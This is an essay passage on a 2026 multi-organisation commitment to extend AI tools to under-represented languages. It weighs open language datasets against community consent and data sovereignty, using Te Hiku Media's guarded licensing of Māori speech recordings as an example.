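Large organisations have recently taken an interest in language data. The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, a 2026 joint commitment, lists 61 participants, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, Mistral, the OpenAI Foundation, the World Bank, UNICEF, Senegal's digital ministry and African groups such as Masakhane and Data Science Nigeria. They aim to enable an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages are under-represented in AI to use AI tools in their own language and voice within five years.

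Within a year, the participants intend to speed up work on open language data, tests that track progress, tools built from the data, and safe use. They also promise to collect data with consent and to support local ownership and research. The commitment sets no budget and leaves each participant's contribution unspecified. Its goal covers language but not local knowledge, so the participants could meet it even if a farmer in Malawi got fluent advice in Chichewa that assumed American farming conditions.

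Some communities object to data collection itself. They may believe that only certain people should know about a ceremony or a healing practice. They may also suspect that outside companies will profit from their knowledge and sell it back to them. Paying individual contributors doesn't fully answer either objection, because one person can agree to share something that others consider restricted.

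In response, the Gates Foundation text promises to protect "privacy, consent, and data sovereignty". Data sovereignty means a community's right to decide how others use its data. The promise is hard to reconcile with the plan to release data under open licences for every developer to use. Once a dataset is open, a community has little practical control over who trains on it, and the dataset's influence is difficult to remove from a finished model.

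Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, chose tighter control over its data. In 2018 it collected more than 300 hours of recorded Māori speech from about 2,500 people in ten days, and used the recordings to build speech recognition. It did not release the data openly. Its licence follows the Māori principle of *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and requires anyone who wants access to respect Māori values, keep to the uses that contributors agreed to, and pass benefits back to Māori. Such terms may keep the data out of general-purpose models. That is acceptable for a community that wants to keep some of its knowledge to itself, even though it would count as a gap on a benchmark.
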